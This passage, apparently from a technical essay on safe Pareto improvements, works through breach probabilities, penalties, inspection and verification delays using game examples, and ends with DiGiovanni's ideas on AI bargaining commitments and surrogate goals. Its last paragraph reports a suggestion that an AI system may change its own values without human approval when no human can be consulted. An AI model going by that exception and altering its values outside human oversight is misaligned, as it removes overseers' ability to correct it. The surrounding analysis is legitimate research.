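Suppose Country 1 would have won the disputed part by default, for a payoff of 5. Under the transformation 0.6v + 2, its expected payoff is still 5, from a two-in-three chance of FN/FA and a one-in-three chance of FA/FN. If the draw selects FN/FA and Country 2 plays PA instead of submitting, Country 1 gets −10 instead of 8, a loss of 18. If Country 2 does this with probability ε when it has to submit, Country 1's expected payoff is 5 − 12ε, so any chance of a breach leaves it worse off than under the default.

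The countries could instead use v + 1, which raises every payoff by 1. If Country 1 would have won by default, it now expects 6, from FN/FA with probability 7/9 and FA/FN with probability 2/9. The possible breach lowers this to 6 − 14ε, which is at least 5 as long as ε is at most 1/14, or about 7%. Country 2 might also break its promise when the draw selects FA/FN, by playing PA instead of FN, which would give Country 1 −10 instead of −1. If this breach is just as likely, the limit on ε falls to 1/16.

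The next table compares these schemes with 1.08v + 0.8, which gives the winner as much as possible without making war worse. It counts only breaches at FN/FA.

| Transformation | Country 1's token payoff if it would have won | Probability of FN/FA | Expected loss from breaches | Highest safe breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6v + 2 | 5 | 2/3 | 12ε | 0 |
| v + 1 | 6 | 7/9 | 14ε | 1/14 |
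| 1.08v + 0.8 | 6.2 | 4/5 | 14.4ε | 1/12 |

The last scheme leaves the payoffs from war unchanged, so it has no margin there. It does not need one, because a country whose opponent backs out of a promised war gets 5 instead of −10. The scheme that softens war the most gives the least protection against breaches, because it leaves the winner no margin.

Other kinds of promise can be more robust. In the altered temptation game, Player 1 promises to give up T1 and T2, and Player 2 gets 0 if Player 1 breaks that promise. Player 2 is most exposed if the players would otherwise have reached T2/C2. In that case he gets 5 if Player 1 complies, compared with 4 by default, so he does at least as well on average as long as the probability of a breach is no more than 1/5.

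Transfers often leave one player with no margin for missed payments. In Asymmetric Chicken, Player 2 swerves where he would have dared, and he needs a payment of 4 from Player 1 to get back to his default payoff of 5. Any risk that Player 1 will not pay leaves him worse off. Player 1 could remove this risk by putting the money in escrow before play. In 71% of the random games with a transfer SPI, one player likewise gains nothing from any transfer SPI.

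#### Compensating the victim

If the players can transfer payoff, a penalty can protect the victim as well as deter the breach. Suppose a court establishes half of all breaches at FN/FA, and Country 2 must then transfer 36 to Country 1. Country 1 loses 18 from a breach but receives 18 in compensation on average. A penalty of 22 would be enough to deter Country 2, but on average it would cover only 11 of Country 1's loss. With that smaller penalty, Country 1 could tolerate a breach probability of about 18% under v + 1.

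Compensation gives Country 1 a reason to make false accusations. It also leaves Country 1 unprotected when the court misses a breach, since the guarantee holds only on average.

#### Breaches that players expect

These limits assume that the countries announce the same tokens as they would if every promise were sure to be kept, but a risk of breaches changes what the tokens are worth. Suppose the countries use v + 1, a country that has to submit breaks its promise one time in 20, and the expected penalty exactly cancels its gain. Suppose also that two announcements of Token PA lead to PA/PA, FN/FA and FA/FN with equal probability. A country should then announce Token PN only if it thinks its opponent is less than 21.0% likely to do the same, compared with 23.1% in the original game. A country that puts this probability at 22% would have sent its navy in the original game but now announces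 Token PA. The two games are no longer isomorphic, so the proof of safety fails even though breaches are rare enough to satisfy the limit of 1/14.

The effect is stronger when drivers in Chicken sell their surplus to an outsider. Each driver owes the buyer 12 after a double dare. If each expects to avoid paying half the time without a penalty, a double dare is worth −3 to her instead of −9, so she has reason to dare more often, like the rich driver in the section on payments. The missed payments directly harm only the buyer, but a driver who would have won by default may now face an opponent who also dares.

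#### A margin for surrogate goals

A designer of surrogate goals can also allow for an extortionist's doubts. The extortionist may prefer to threaten the warehouse because he isn't sure that the company's agent cares about the shed, so DiGiovanni suggests compensating him for this risk. For example, if a threat against the shed would cost him 10 to carry out, the agent could respond as it would to an equally credible threat against the warehouse that would cost him 12. The ratio of these costs, which DiGiovanni calls α, is 1.2. If the agent's promise were perfectly credible, a ratio just above 1 would be enough.

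The price, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains, is a weaker bargaining position for the target.

### Breaches that nobody can prove

Sauerberg and Oesterheld count a promise as ex post verifiable if either the other players or an outside observer can check it. Only a check by an outside observer directly helps a court. In the temptation game, for example, Player 2 can tell from his own payoff whether Player 1 gave in to temptation. If she did, and nobody else can see his payoff or her action, he knows she broke her promise but cannot prove it.

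If a buyer and a supplier both know the quality of a part but a court cannot judge it, economists call the quality observable but not verifiable. Such facts are central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) developed. The buyer and supplier can't usefully make the price depend on quality, so they will have to bargain again once the part exists. The supplier expects the buyer to capture some of the benefit of a better part, so it invests too little in quality. Ownership then matters because it determines who decides what the contract doesn't cover.

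If the court can never establish a breach, p is zero and a larger penalty does not deter it. The players may still be able to enforce their promises if they value their future relationship enough. Suppose they play the altered temptation game every year, and if Player 1 breaks her promise, Player 2 will never trust it again. She can gain up to 4 once by breaking it, but then loses the improvement of 1 in every later year. If a payoff next year is worth δ times as much to her as the same payoff now, these losses are worth δ/(1 − δ). She has no reason to break her promise if δ is at least 0.8.

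By the same calculation, δ must be at least 11/12 (about 0.92) for the Seaway Dispute under v + 1 if every breach is discovered. If a country discovers only half of its opponent's breaches, δ must be at least 22/23 (about 0.96). These figures assume that a discovered breach returns both countries to the default permanently and that their default play stays the same over time, so they depend on a prediction about future play, which the original SPI did not need.

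#### When honest players look guilty

Observers can also report a breach that never happened. If they report a real breach with probability d and a false one with probability f, an honest player expects to lose fL, and a player who breaks her promise expects to lose dL. The condition for deterrence becomes g ≤ (d − f)L.

Suppose observers of the Seaway Dispute catch half of real breaches and wrongly accuse an honest country 5% of the time. To deter breaches, the penalty then has to be at least 11/0.45, or about 24.4. False accusations therefore cost an honest country about 1.22 on average, which is more than the 1 it gains from the agreement. If this risk is the same after every pair of tokens, each default payoff v becomes about v − 0.22 instead of v + 1. The game is still isomorphic to the original, but both countries would have done better without the agreement.

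If each country instead pays its penalties to the other, the false alarms cancel out on average, and each again expects v + 1. This works only if the observers can tell which country to accuse. In Green and Porter's (1984) model of a cartel, firms see only the market price, so they cannot tell whether a low price was caused by weak demand or by a firm secretly producing too much. To discourage cheating, they have to fight a price war whenever the price falls low enough, even if nobody cheated.

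Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) studied repeated games in which everyone sees the same imperfect signal of what the players did. They proved that if the players are patient enough and the signal can statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's, the players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold her to. Their construction shifts future payoff from one player to another instead of destroying it. So cooperation can survive missed breaches, but this theorem, like the other folk theorems, does not guarantee that each player does at least as well as she would by default.

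### Paying to check

Sometimes an observer can establish a breach only by paying to do so. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) traces the study of this problem to Townsend (1979). In Townsend's model, an entrepreneur privately learns how much a project has earned and reports it to an investor, who can verify the report at a cost. Under the best contract, which resembles a debt, the investor verifies the report only when it states a low income. The entrepreneur has no reason to overstate his earnings if doing so only means paying more.

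Players who promise transfers can use the same principle. If Player 1 in Asymmetric Chicken pays the full 4, nobody has to examine her finances. If she pays only 1 and says she cannot afford more, the contract can require an audit. This saves the cost of auditing players who pay in full, but someone still has to pay for an audit when a player really has run out of money.

#### Who inspects the inspector

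Random inspections can be cheaper than checking every time. Suppose nobody knows whether Country 2 submitted at FN/FA unless an inspector pays 1 to find out. If she finds a breach, she collects a penalty of 22 from Country 2. She needs to inspect only half the time, because the expected penalty is then 11, which cancels Country 2's gain of 11 from a breach.

However, if Country 2 always complies, the inspector loses 1 on every inspection and would rather stay at home. If she stays at home, Country 2 has no reason to comply. In equilibrium, she inspects half the time and Country 2 breaks its promise one time in 22, just often enough for her to break even. Country 1's expected loss from these breaches is 14/22, or about 0.64, less than its margin of 1 under v + 1.

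If an inspection costs 2 instead, Country 2 breaks its promise one time in 11. Country 1 loses about 1.27 on average and would have done better under the default. Doubling the penalty to 44 brings the breach rate back to one in 22, and the inspector has to inspect only a quarter of the time.

An inspector who could commit to inspecting slightly more than half the time would prevent these breaches. But this promise has the same problem as a driver's promise to dare with probability 1/6. If she stays at home, she can claim that her private draw came out against inspecting. The contract would need a public draw, held after Country 2 has acted, to determine whether she has to inspect.

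Ahmadzadeh studies how much this kind of commitment matters for a regulator who sets pollution limits. The firm knows how far it can cut its emissions, and the regulator can pay for an inspection to find out. If she can commit to both her limits and her inspections, she inspects some firms at random and rewards those that reported truthfully with a more lenient limit. Earlier, Border and Sobel (1987) also gave examples of optimal contracts with rare inspections and large rewards.

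If the regulator can commit only to her limits or only to her inspections, then in the equilibrium she likes best, she either always inspects after a given report or never does. Commitment to limits is enough to make the inspections credible, because she can bind herself to respond to a skipped inspection with a limit so strict that the firm refuses it and she gets nothing.

An SPI contract could similarly pay the inspector only when she delivers a report with evidence of what happened, which would give her a reason to inspect every time. In the Seaway example, inspection would then cost 1 for every draw of FN/FA instead of an average of 1/2, and the countries would have to subtract their share of the cost from the improvement.

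### When verification comes too late

A penalty deters less if it comes after the person who broke the promise has stopped caring about it. Suppose a leader has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and does not care what happens to her country after she leaves. If investigators take three years to establish a breach, there is about a 51% chance that she will still be in office. With a detection rate of 50%, the penalty needed to deter her rises from 22 to about 43.

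Early detection also lets the victim respond before the damage is done. Suppose the draw selects FN/FA, Country 1 can see Country 2's move before it moves itself, and the contract releases Country 1 from its promise if Country 2 breaks its promise. If Country 2 announces a partial claim, Country 1 can send its navy to the disputed part and get 5. Country 2's best breach is therefore to send its own navy there. Country 1 then does best to back down, which leaves it with 0 and Country 2 with 5. Country 2's gain from the breach is 6 instead of 11, and Country 1's loss is 8 instead of 18. Under v + 1, Country 1 can tolerate a breach probability of about 16%, compared with 7% when it learns of the breach too late.

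#### Two demands for 60%

Late verification can cause a conflict even if everybody keeps their promises. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each system can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both might lock in their demands before either finds out what the other has done. The demands would then add up to 120%, and neither successor could back down.

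The risk that two systems commit to incompatible demands depends on how long verification takes compared with the period in which they make their commitments. Suppose each commits at a random moment within the same ten days. Each demands 60%, but settles for 40% if it has already verified that the other demands 60%. They commit to incompatible demands 19% of the time if verification takes a day, and less than 1% of the time if it takes an hour.

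Faster verification may help less than this suggests. The system that commits first gets 60% and the other gets 40%, so each has a reason to act before the other. If both end up acting within a single day and verification takes a tenth of a day, the risk is again 19%.

Each system could instead make a conditional commitment, promising to withdraw its demand if it discovers an incompatible one. DiGiovanni warns that this may not solve the problem, because each system may fear that the other will exploit its willingness to withdraw. Suppose two systems with revocable demands would get 50% each, but a system with a firm demand would get 60% against an opponent with a revocable one, leaving the opponent 40%. If both make firm demands, they fight and each get less than 40%. Each system does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, so the choice between the two kinds of commitment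 is itself a game of Chicken.

An SPI could make the clash less harmful without requiring either system to lower its demand. DiGiovanni describes parties who agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. But the successors can do this only if their instructions allow it. DiGiovanni worries that early AI systems or their developers may make hasty commitments that rule out SPIs, and notes that a conflict could also break out before an SPI is in place.

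The order of commitments may matter for surrogate goals too. If a system adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how much to demand, it already cares about the threats it will face when it makes that decision. If it sets its demands first, it can be more aggressive, because it expects any threats to target something it does not yet care about. Other parties may then refuse to go along with the surrogate goal. This is one reason DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals might work only if they come before all other bargaining commitments.

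A sensible safety rule could prevent an SPI when it is needed. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change. The surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit the damage from further conflict. DiGiovanni suggests that developers make an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.
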